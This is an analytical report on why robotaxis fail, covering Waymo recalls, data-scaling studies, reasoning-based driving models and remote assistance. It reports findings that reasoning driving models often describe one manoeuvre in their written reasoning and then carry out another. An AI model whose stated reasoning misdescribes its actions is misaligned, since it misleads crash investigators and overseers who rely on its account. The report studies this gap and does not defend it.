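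In Phoenix, the cars failed because they didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo said, the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. For instance, if traffic brakes sharply beside a row of cones, the software may choose a gap between two cones as the safest place to steer, even if it has detected every cone correctly.

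In May, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. Slade told CBS News that he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up". It eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down if it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in construction zones, and Waymo gave its remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of them received the update. Paying riders may have returned later, since Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*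 dates the resumption of freeway service only to the summer.

By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

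A day later, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came up behind a *traffic break*, in which California Highway Patrol officers hold traffic behind their cars while someone clears debris from the road. The Waymo headed for a gap beside the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved to block the gap, and the Waymo returned to the line of traffic (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

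The California DMV's freeway ban followed on 11 November and covered testing as well as service. The agency pointed out that the cars had entered construction zones again after Waymo took corrective action for the May incidents. The ban will stay until the company shows it has fixed the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a second recall for closed lanes (26E086), which covers 4,488 cars. It had no final remedy, Rivers found the same on 30 November, and the cars are staying off freeways in the meantime.

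The June update may have reduced the rate of incidents per mile, even though the number of incidents fell only slightly. The cars had 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and added freeway service in Austin in September, so the cars may well have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. If they drove three times as many, the rate per mile fell by about 70%.

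The counts are also too small to show much. Even if all 24 incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the number of incidents, before adjusting for miles driven, would run from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 90%. They weren't independent, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, so statistically they are closer to three events than to 13.

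We can be more confident that the update didn't make the cars reliable at closures. The lapses near Burlingame are the strongest evidence, because they involved a construction zone on a Bay Area freeway, exactly the situation Waymo had been trying to fix. The traffic break is weaker evidence, because police cars rather than construction had closed the road, and a decent fix for construction zones might not cover that.

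### A police officer's hand signal

The last case ended in a crash. On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises recall notice 26E087.

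Waymo's original crash report is probably the one in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), though the public copy hides the day. It places the collision in Austin at 10:01 a.m. The other car had entered the intersection because an officer directed it to. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars collided at a reported 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars needed a tow. Waymo marked the car as inside its operating domain, so it expects its software to handle intersections that police control.

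Software that chooses a new path many times a second has to carry some information over from one moment to the next. Here it seems to have kept the officer's instruction only while the officer was in view. A programmer could make it store the instruction for longer, but would then have to decide when the instruction expires. If the car waits for the same officer to wave it on, it may block the road long after the officer has left. If it waits ten seconds, it may repeat the crash. People usually decide by working out that the officer is still standing behind the truck.

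Waymo started sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed the recall on 19 November. AutoSpies reports that part of the delay in publishing the recall came from discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control.

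Finding out whether the update works will take a while. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a car meets a hand-directed intersection once every 50,000 miles, and that something hides the officer in one of every 20 such encounters. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would then meet a hidden officer four times a week. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1% would take 300 successes in a row, or almost a year and a half of driving.

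*Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that a Waymo drove through police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix on the night of 20 November. This is a single report by a small local outlet, and tape isn't a hand signal, so the incident doesn't count against the update. But it is another case of police closing a road without cones or construction signs.

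### Sorting the faults

The table gives Waymo's description of the fault in each case and where the case stood at the end of November 2026. Closed lanes have two rows because the spring incidents in the two places had different causes.

| Case | Fault | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Side effect of an improvement, which led to a wrong priority | Software, November 2025 | More incidents; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
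| Flooded roads | Hazard detected, response too weak | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Ramp closures, Phoenix | Not recognised | Better tracking of closures, then software in June 2026 | More closed-lane incidents from October |
| Coned-off lanes, Bay Area | Wrong priority, not recognised, or both | Software, June 2026 | More closed-lane incidents from October; freeway ban |
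| Police hand signal | Instruction not retained | Software, September to November 2026 | Too early to tell |

The closed-lane cases were the only ones in which the software definitely failed to recognise what was there. In the others it had detected the bus, the water or the officer's signal, and the error came later, when it weighed one consideration against another or dropped one. Training on more pictures of school buses would have done little to help a car that had already stopped for one. Most of these cases don't fit the assumption, often made in discussions of rare failures, that the car meets something it can't identify.

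The situations were also ordinary. Buses, floods, roadworks and police officers are all covered in the handbook for learner drivers, which would be odd if Waymo's remaining failures came mainly from an endless supply of strange objects. Recurring failures are more likely to lead to recalls, though, because lawyers and regulators need a defect they can name, and a school district will complain every time there is a problem with buses. A car that misbehaves once because of a sofa and once because of a parade doesn't produce a recall, so the recalls are weak evidence of how many one-off failures there were.

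The school-bus case is the best evidence that the remaining work was engineering. Waymo's staff found the cause with methods they already had and removed it within weeks, and if the citations really stopped in March, the repair eventually worked. But they underestimated the work, and needed several more months after they believed they had finished.

The case also contradicts the earlier example of repeated fixing, which assumed that no fix or improvement ever caused a new failure. Suppose every release adds two new types of failure and engineers then have a 50% chance of fixing any given type in each round. The list will shrink to about four types and stay there, because engineers will then fix about two per round while each release adds two. If the chance is only 5%, the list settles at about 40. A company in this position always has failures left, even though all are fixable. It can still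 run a safe service if it catches new failures early, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first school-bus event without a citation to prompt it.

Strigini's warning that relying on a safety record means assuming the software hasn't changed applies here. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the software release that caused the problem.

It is hard to tell whether the flood failure needs only engineering work. The car had detected the water, so the missing piece looks small, perhaps a better estimate of depth or a stricter rule about when to stop. Waymo could presumably have taken less than a week to make its cars stop for every sheet of water, and it may have held back because of the false alarms this would cause. In that case the problem would be ordinary engineering. But suspending service in the rain doesn't show whether engineers can fix the software.

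The hand-signal failure gives some support to both readings. Yu and colleagues use an officer who overrules a traffic light as an example of a scene that needs reasoning. The Waymo handled that part, stopping when the officer told it to, but it did not retain the instruction while the officer was temporarily out of sight. Programmers have long known how to store a fact, but they also have to specify when the instruction ends, and that may depend on what the officer is trying to do. If the update works for an officer behind a truck but fails when one officer takes over from another, that would support the critics.

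The failures at closed lanes are the strongest evidence for a missing capability. A ramp sign, a row of cones, a line of patrol cars and a strip of police tape look nothing alike, but they all mean that a stretch of road is closed. A driver who understands that doesn't need to learn each one separately. Waymo's cars have got all four wrong at least once, which is roughly what one would expect if the software learns closures by their appearance.

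It isn't conclusive. The cars may handle thousands of closures correctly every week, and Waymo hasn't said how many they meet. A half-finished recognition system would fail on all four as well. In the invented example of repeated fixing, where one failure type in ten was resistant at the start, a type that survives two attempts has a 29% chance of being resistant. If we count the measures of April and the software of June as two attempts on closed lanes, we should be clearly more worried than at the start, but still think it more likely than not that ordinary work will succeed. A third failure would raise the figure to 43%. (With a more pessimistic starting assumption, all of these numbers go up.)

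Waymo's next remedy will therefore be a useful test of whether a fix for one situation carries over to another. California has asked for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. If Waymo's fix for construction zones also stops the cars from driving around traffic breaks, that will be some public evidence that such fixes can carry over.

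### Are recalls just part of growing?

In a statement that Engadget published, Waymo called the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands to more complex places to drive. Hogan was more critical in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writing that nobody who had followed the company closely should be surprised. He noted that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the usual rules and follow an officer's instructions, and that Waymo's cars hadn't been handling this well.

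Waymo's view is fair about freeways. The company had offered freeway rides for only five months when the first listed incident occurred, and a new operating domain will bring new failures at first. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of danger, because a company that promptly reports every defect will have more recalls than one that does not. Waymo had finished fixing the hand-signal fault 13 days before it filed that recall, and it filed the school-bus recall more than three weeks after the first fix.

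The explanation works less well for school buses, which the cars had encountered on city streets for years. It also doesn't account for a second recall over much the same failure as the first. When Waymo returned its cars to freeways in June, it was in effect predicting that the remedy would hold, and within 14 weeks that prediction proved wrong. That counts against calling the remaining work engineering, even if the next update succeeds.

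Waymo also did not always act before the authorities did. NHTSA had been investigating the school-bus incidents for over six weeks when the company decided on a recall, and California's freeway ban came eight days before the second recall for closed lanes. Waymo calls the November recalls voluntary, which is accurate in the legal sense.

### Failures at Zoox, Baidu and Tesla

Other companies' failures look broadly similar, although much less detail is available. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 cars in May 2025 after an empty one in Las Vegas wrongly predicted that a car emerging from a driveway would keep moving, and collided with it. A change to Waymo's prediction software also triggered its trouble with school buses. In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 cars because they sometimes crossed the centre line near intersections.

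In August 2025 a Baidu robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a deep construction pit in Chongqing, China. The accident resembles Waymo's closed-lane incidents but had a worse outcome, and it suggests that closures are difficult for Baidu's software as well as Waymo's. There is no public account of what the car detected, so nobody outside Baidu can say whether it missed the barriers or gave them too little weight.

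Tesla is the hardest to compare. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million of its cars after reports that its driver-assistance software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. A person at the wheel is supposed to step in, so the reports reflect lapses by the driver as well as the software. For its robotaxis in Austin, Tesla had the written accounts in its 2025 crash reports withheld as confidential business information, so readers could see that a car had hit something and roughly how fast it was going, but couldn't sort the crashes by fault.

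## Tests of whether data or reasoning closes the gap

Recalls and crash reports describe failures, but they can't show whether ten times as much data would have prevented them. Researchers can test that by training versions of a driving model that differ in only one respect, then scoring each version in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene, and the researchers compare it with the path a human driver took. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the plan moment by moment, so an early mistake affects everything that follows.

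### More data in general

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of this kind. Waymo researchers trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. Each model uses five seconds of traffic to predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. Training compute varied more than a hundredfold.

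The prediction error fell smoothly as the budget grew, and the best fit was a power law with a constant added:

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *L*∞

Here *C* is the amount of computing, and *L*∞ is the error that would remain however large the computing budget became. The researchers found that the number of training examples should grow as *C*^0.44 to get the most from a budget. A hundredfold increase in computing therefore goes with only about 7.6 times the data, a narrow range compared with the 10,000-fold increase that one more nine could require.

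The researchers then gave the models a route and had them drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car hit something, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell as computing increased, and the curve again seemed to be levelling off towards a constant. This supports the view that the remaining work is engineering, because better prediction led to better driving. But we can't treat the constant as a count of permanent failures, since a run could fail just because the car was more cautious than the person.

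Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constant comes mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified input. The input seems especially important. The models receive the position, speed and outline of each road user, along with road lines and traffic lights, but nothing that describes a raised hand, so no amount of this data could teach them to obey the police officer in Waymo's hand-signal case. Engineers could add the missing information without inventing anything, so a flattening curve doesn't necessarily mean that learning has reached a limit.

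The study gives separate curves for Waymo's own car, other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but not for rare and common scenes. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which used between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings, separates results for lane keeping, lane changes and turns. Larger networks improved faster on all three once there was plenty of data. All three are everyday manoeuvres, where nobody disputes that data helps.

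*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutes, reports less encouraging results. It used up to 4 million clips, about 30,000 hours of driving. In the open-loop test, the average distance between the planned path and the human path fell following a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. The closed-loop results did not follow such a law. The safety score rose quickly at first, but its rise slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 clips, and obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly.

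This differs from Waymo's result, where the open-loop and closed-loop tests agreed. This may be partly because Waymo's researchers enlarged the network along with the data, while Zheng and colleagues seem to have kept theirs the same size. Their closed-loop test also had only 100 scenes and wasn't matched to the open-loop one.

### Finding a rare failure and training on it

Companies can work on a rare failure by searching the recordings they already have instead of waiting for more miles. Suppose a car fails to brake for a low, grey object that blends into the road. Engineers first need a guess about the cause, for example that the network gives too little weight to small objects with low contrast. They then look for similar scenes. Software can convert each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar numbers and engineers can search by description.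 If the network also fails on many of the clips they find, the guess was probably right, and the engineers can train on some of the clips and keep the rest for testing.

Mobileye says that Meteor, a tool it announced in May 2026, automates this whole process, from spotting the failure to picking the training examples. The low-contrast obstacle is the company's example. Mobileye hasn't published any measured results for Meteor.

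Waymo has published figures for the search step. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built a public dataset of rare scenes by searching 6.39 million miles of recordings with hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images. The search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers rejected about 70% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would record about 1,200 miles of such scenes weekly, spread over 11 categories that include roadworks, animals and emergency vehicles.

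Adding training clips of a manoeuvre that a model does badly can reduce its error. Zheng and colleagues chose one in which the car moves from a side road to a main road at highway speed. They increased the number of clips of it from 643 to 2,569 while keeping the training set at 2 million clips, and the distance error on that manoeuvre fell by about 25%. At their scaling exponent of 0.188, a company that collected more data without changing the mix of manoeuvres would need about 7 million extra clips for the same improvement.

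Searching for clips saves a lot of training and labelling but not much driving, because the fleet still has to record the 1,926 added clips. If the manoeuvre makes up 643 of every 2 million clips, that means recording about 6 million. Searching therefore favours companies that already have a huge archive. Adding clips also brings diminishing returns. Going by this manoeuvre and one other that the researchers tested, quadrupling the clips cuts the error by a quarter to a third. If that continued, cutting the error tenfold would take thousands of times as many clips, although two manoeuvres are too few for a reliable forecast.

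### Checking that nothing else got worse

After retraining, engineers have to make sure the fix hasn't caused new failures elsewhere, called *regressions*. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a car meets a low grey object once in 100,000 miles, and that retraining cuts its failure rate there from 40% to 10%. That prevents three failures per million miles. If the new network also brakes hard for a shadow once in 200,000 miles, it adds five, so the car fails more often overall.

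Engineers look for regressions by running the new version of the software on old recordings, as Waymo does. In simulation, they can easily run enough miles to rule out a new failure that happens as often as once in a million miles. The harder problem is that the people in a recording don't react. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, a recorded pedestrian still walks as before. Engineers can replace some of the recorded road users with simulated ones, as Baniodeh and colleagues did, but the reliability of the check then depends on how realistically the simulated ones behave.

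Passing these checks guarantees little about how the software will perform on the road. Waymo's August 2025 release presumably went through them and still caused the school-bus failures, and the June 2026 remedy for closed lanes failed.

### Making rare scenes

If the recordings contain only a few examples, engineers can generate more. Mobileye's second tool, Genario, rebuilds a failure as realistic synthetic video and then varies it. The tool can show the obstacle at night, in snow or in glare, change its shape, or move it to another part of the lane.

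A more general approach uses a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how a scene will develop. Many world models generate the next frames of a video. Baniodeh and colleagues call Waymo's predictor of eight road users a simple form of world model, and note that engineers can adapt such a model to control the other road users in a simulation. The simulated drivers can then respond to the car.

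A generator trained on the same recordings will probably have the same gaps, and *A Tale of Tails* showed how that can stop progress. Mobileye also designed Meteor to ignore what the company calls "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they practically never repeat. That is a sensible use of effort, but it leaves out the failures that make a heavy tail so hard to deal with.

The variations Mobileye describes also mostly change how things look. They should help a network detect an obstacle, but detection wasn't the problem in most of Waymo's recall cases. To fix those failures by simulation, engineers would have to vary the situation, for example how long a truck hides a police officer and whether she is still there afterwards.

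### How a reasoning model drives

Nvidia's Alpamayo approaches rare scenes differently. It is a *reasoning model*, meaning it describes the scene in words before choosing a path. According to a design comparison in *UniUGP* (2025), a ByteDance paper, the first version of Alpamayo was built on Cosmos-Reason, a network that handles both pictures and text.

This network takes in the camera images, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "turn right". It then writes a short account, one piece of a word at a time. For example, it might write that roadworks have closed the right side of the lane, so the car should slow down and steer slightly left. A separate part of the model then uses the images and this account to produce the path for the car to follow.

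That second part works by *flow matching*. During training, engineers mix random noise into a path that a real driver followed, and the network learns to change the mixture back towards the real path. On the road, the network starts with pure noise and adjusts it in steps until it becomes a plausible path.

Reasoning in words is meant to let the model apply general knowledge to a scene unlike any in its training data, such as an unfamiliar kind of road closure.

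### The KITScenes comparison

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested how well reasoning models handle unusual scenes. They recorded driving in south-west Germany for two years and selected 1,000 nine-second scenes for a dataset called KITScenes LongTail. The scenes include road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h. They ran published models on 400 of the scenes without further training.

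Each plan gets a manoeuvre score from 0 to 10, based on which of several reference paths it most resembles. A path like the expert driver's scores 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable path that doesn't follow the instruction scores 4. Driving off the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. A plan that matches none of the references scores 3.5, and a jerky or winding plan can lose up to two points.

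| Model | Writes out its reasoning? | Mean score | Mean score without the reasoning | Scenes where the path follows all stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | | |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | | |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | | |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning, scored well above UniAD, a conventional model that goes from sensor data to a path without words. But AutoVLA, which also writes out its reasoning, scored lower than both UniAD and DMAD. UniAD and both versions of Alpamayo had a median score of 3.5, so they did about equally well in a typical scene, and Alpamayo's lead comes from the other scenes.

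The models also differ in much more than reasoning. UniAD's public version was trained on nuScenes. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 5.6 hours of driving for nuScenes and 1,700 hours for the public dataset associated with Alpamayo. Alpamayo's lead could be due largely to its training data, in which case the comparison supports the view that data closes the gap.

The test is also open-loop, so no other road user reacts to the plan. To check how much this matters, Wagner and colleagues compared their score with a closed-loop one on simulated scenes and found a correlation of 0.59. That is decent, but it leaves a lot of room for a model to score well on the open-loop test and still drive badly.

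### Models that ignore their own reasoning

The paper's other main finding, which its title refers to, is that the models often plan a path that doesn't match the actions they describe. A model might write that it will slow down and steer left, and then plan to go straight on at the same speed. The researchers compared the steering and speed changes that each of the ten models described with the path it produced. Even for the most consistent model, Cosmos-Reason2, the path included every described change in only half of the scenes.

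The researchers used simple equations for how a car moves to turn each model's stated actions into a path. For eight of the ten models, this path scored higher on average than the one the model had produced itself. For the two Alpamayo models, which drove best in the test, it scored lower, so they did better by departing from their stated actions.

The researchers also hid the written account from the part of each model that produces the path. As the table shows, the scores hardly changed, and three of the four models did slightly better. When the researchers made Alpamayo write nonsense instead, its paths stayed mostly sensible.

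This is strong evidence that Alpamayo's written account isn't what makes it drive well. The model may still do some reasoning internally that it doesn't put into words, as the researchers acknowledge. But the written account can't be guiding the car through scenes it has never encountered, which is what its supporters hoped it would do. The account would also be a poor record for crash investigators, because it often describes something the car didn't do.

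### Reasoning as a way to train

Training a model to explain scenes may improve its driving even if it writes no explanations while driving. Huang and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles and the self-driving company Motional, tested this under better-controlled conditions. Their dataset has 20,000 20-second clips of difficult scenes from four US cities. A language model wrote notes on where things were, why the driver acted as they did and what would have happened if they had acted differently, and people checked the notes.

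The researchers trained several versions of one model on the same clips with the same target paths, varying only the notes. They scored each plan from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress, comfort and similarity to the human driver. The version trained without notes scored 64.98, and the version trained with all three kinds scored 73.09. None of the versions wrote out reasoning during the test.

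This is the best evidence that reasoning helps, because so little else changed. The gain is small by the standards of this dispute, though. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 5.1 to about 3.8 points for collisions and from 7.9 to about 3.8 for leaving the road. The second drop is roughly a halving, well short of the tenfold reduction needed to add a nine of reliability. The test is also open-loop, and similarity to the human driver has the largest weight in the score after the two safety checks.

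Writing out the reasoning during driving didn't help here either. A version that did this scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per plan, while the most similar version without written reasoning scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. At 25 mph a car travels about 19 metres in 1.7 seconds, so the delay alone could cause a crash. Yu and colleagues argue for putting reasoning at the centre of the system, but they call this conflict between slow deliberation and fast control fundamental and unresolved.

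Huang and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5 without training it on their clips. It scored 50.45, while UniAD, which they had trained on the clips, scored 55.65. The two models ranked in the opposite order on KITScenes. In this test, at least, training on similar scenes helped more than the ability to write about them.

### Results on Waymo's rare scenes

Outside teams competed on Waymo's dataset of 4,021 clips, which allows another comparison. Trained raters scored several possible paths in each scene out of 10, taking off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model gets the score of the best-rated path that its own plan stays close to. The model's score never drops below 4, even if its plan turns right where every rated path turns left.

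Three reasoning models scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99, and three models without reasoning scored 7.54, 7.72 and 7.78. The two groups largely overlap, and the winner, Poutine, also had the advantage of being trained with the contest's scoring rule as its reward.

Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps a model learn from additional datasets that look different from Waymo's. Their results support this only weakly, because AutoVLA used two additional datasets but came last of the three reasoning models, behind one trained only on Waymo's clips.

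### Has anyone run the transfer test?

None of these comparisons tests transfer from some rare types to others, but Zheng and colleagues come closest. They sorted their clips into 23 types and removed two of the types from the training set: steering around an obstacle at highway speed and waiting to turn. They then trained models on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million clips of the other 21 types.

With 50,000 training clips, the model did worse on the two types left out of its training data than on similar types it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly as the data increased, and the largest model did better on the highway obstacles than on the similar types. It had trained separately on fast driving and on steering slowly around obstacles, and could apparently combine the two.

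This is evidence for step 2, because engineers wouldn't need to collect every combination if networks can put the parts together. It also counts against the idea that networks only memorise whole scenes. But both missing types mostly involve handling the car. Neither requires deciding whose instructions to follow or whether a road is closed, which is where Waymo's cars had trouble.

The test also measured only distance from the human path. On Waymo's rare scenes, Xu and colleagues found that a small distance error was only loosely related to a good score from raters. The researchers who ran the test added more clips but kept to the same 21 types, so we can't tell whether a greater variety of types would have improved transfer.

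Waymo reserves some cities in its dataset for testing, which shows whether a model can handle new streets. Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to a fifth of their training clips, and the score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, but the training set was also smaller. Their clips are already sorted by type, so they could replace all the roadworks clips with other clips and measure how the model does at roadworks with and without the reasoning notes. That would be a fairly easy version of the transfer test.

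### A new capability or more of the same

According to Yu and colleagues, a model's ability to reason emerges from training on text and images at a very large scale. Engineers then adjust the model with driving examples in much the usual way. On this view, a company that switches to a reasoning model is still doing engineering work, but with a richer source of data.

A good counterargument is that the present method learns mostly from recordings of driving, which may lack knowledge found in other text and pictures, such as what a crossing guard is for. On KITScenes, the general-purpose models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which were not built for driving, scored 4.05 and 4.18 from a single front-camera image. Both scored well above UniAD, which received images from all around the car. If this knowledge lets a car handle scenes that driving data alone would never cover, it would be fair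 to call that a new capability, even if the training was ordinary.

So far the experiments favor data over reasoning as the way to close the gap. The clearest gain came from adding explanations to the training data, and the models drove about as well when they couldn't use their own reasoning. If reasoning gave a car a new capability, the car should drive worse without it in unfamiliar scenes and about as well in familiar ones. Most KITScenes scenes were unusual, but Alpamayo drove slightly better in them without its reasoning.

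## Human help, safe stops and limits on where the car drives

A company can sell rides before it has solved the remaining driving failures. It can have people answer queries from the software, make the car stop when no answer comes, and keep it off roads where it drives badly. Waymo built a large taxi business this way, but these workarounds can fail too, sometimes all at once.

### Remote assistance

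In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff only give advice, which the truck's software follows only if it can find a safe way to do so. When a Motional car asks for help, it also sends a proposed plan, and an agent in Las Vegas approves the plan or suggests another. The software checks the surroundings again before the car moves.

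Waymo sends each request for help to an available agent certified for that type of question, rather than having agents watch over particular cars. The question may be whether the car is clean or which way to go around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can also drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, but only if it has almost stopped.

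Waymo reports a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. Sending a picture to an agent and getting a command back therefore typically takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, not counting the agent's thinking time, and a car at 25 mph covers 3 to 6 metres in that time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* treats such delays as a serious risk, citing research in which 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote *assistance*. If a stationary car is waiting to be told which lane to take, half a second hardly matters compared with how soon an agent is free and whether the answer is right.

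### How often the cars get help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people help their cars. May Mobility argued the figures would be misleading without common definitions. Waymo called them trade secrets, though it said requests per mile had fallen materially.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent, but many of the cars are parked or charging. If moving cars average 25 mph, about 950 are on the move at any time, or 14 per agent. The ratio may have changed since, because Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 cars.

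These figures aren't enough to work out the request rate. If agents are busy half the time, they answer one request for every 6 miles the fleet drives if an answer takes 30 seconds, or one for every 57 miles if it takes five minutes. Waymo says most interactions last only seconds, which would allow frequent requests, but the agents might also spend most of a shift waiting.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was more open in 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that people were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, and the company said this meant once every four to five miles. GM stopped funding the robotaxis at the end of 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about any service running today.

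Motional told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by early 2026. It credits the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. If the number of other requests per mile stayed the same, requests about obstacles fell by more than 99%, which would be a great success for ordinary engineering. But Motional gave no totals, so the share may also have fallen because other requests became more common. Either way, most of the requests its staff handle now are of a different kind from most of those in 2022, as one would expect if engineers fix the easy types first.

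### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote assistance can also introduce errors. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a school bus stopped to pick up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and a fifth followed it, but there was no crash.

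This account is preliminary. When the NTSB published it in March, it had not determined a probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too fast.

Waymo told Markey that its software can reject bad advice, but Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on that. Whether the software can do so probably depends on the advice. In an example from Waymo, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride through it. The software could check that suggestion against its sensor data. In Austin, it had requested a fact that it apparently could not determine with confidence, so it had much less to check the answer against. Markey's office also asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence. The lack of one seems an unlikely explanation, since the agent was in Michigan and the staff with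 foreign licences work in the Philippines.

Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each is wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear picture won't make independent mistakes, and the second answer would take more staff time.

### When nobody answers

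A car that gets no answer, loses its connection or detects a fault has to stop safely. Aurora says its trucks would pull off the freeway. Zoox's cars can pull over without a connection, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place. If remote staff can't solve the problem, Motional leaves the car where it stopped and may send a crew.

How safe a stop is depends on where the car ends up. Engineers call the result a *minimal risk condition*, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has campaigned for years for a minimum standard for what counts as one. On the industry's scale, a level 4 system handles its own failures, while a level 3 system needs a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3.

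A stop can also move the danger to somebody else. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The car may have done what its designers intended.

California's transport regulator, the CPUC, used to collect counts of collisions and citations, but no details about cars that stopped when they should have been moving. In 2024 it defined a *stoppage event* as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Companies now have to report these events, but Waymo treats its regular figures as confidential, though it made an exception for one day.

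### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from a human agent before the car goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

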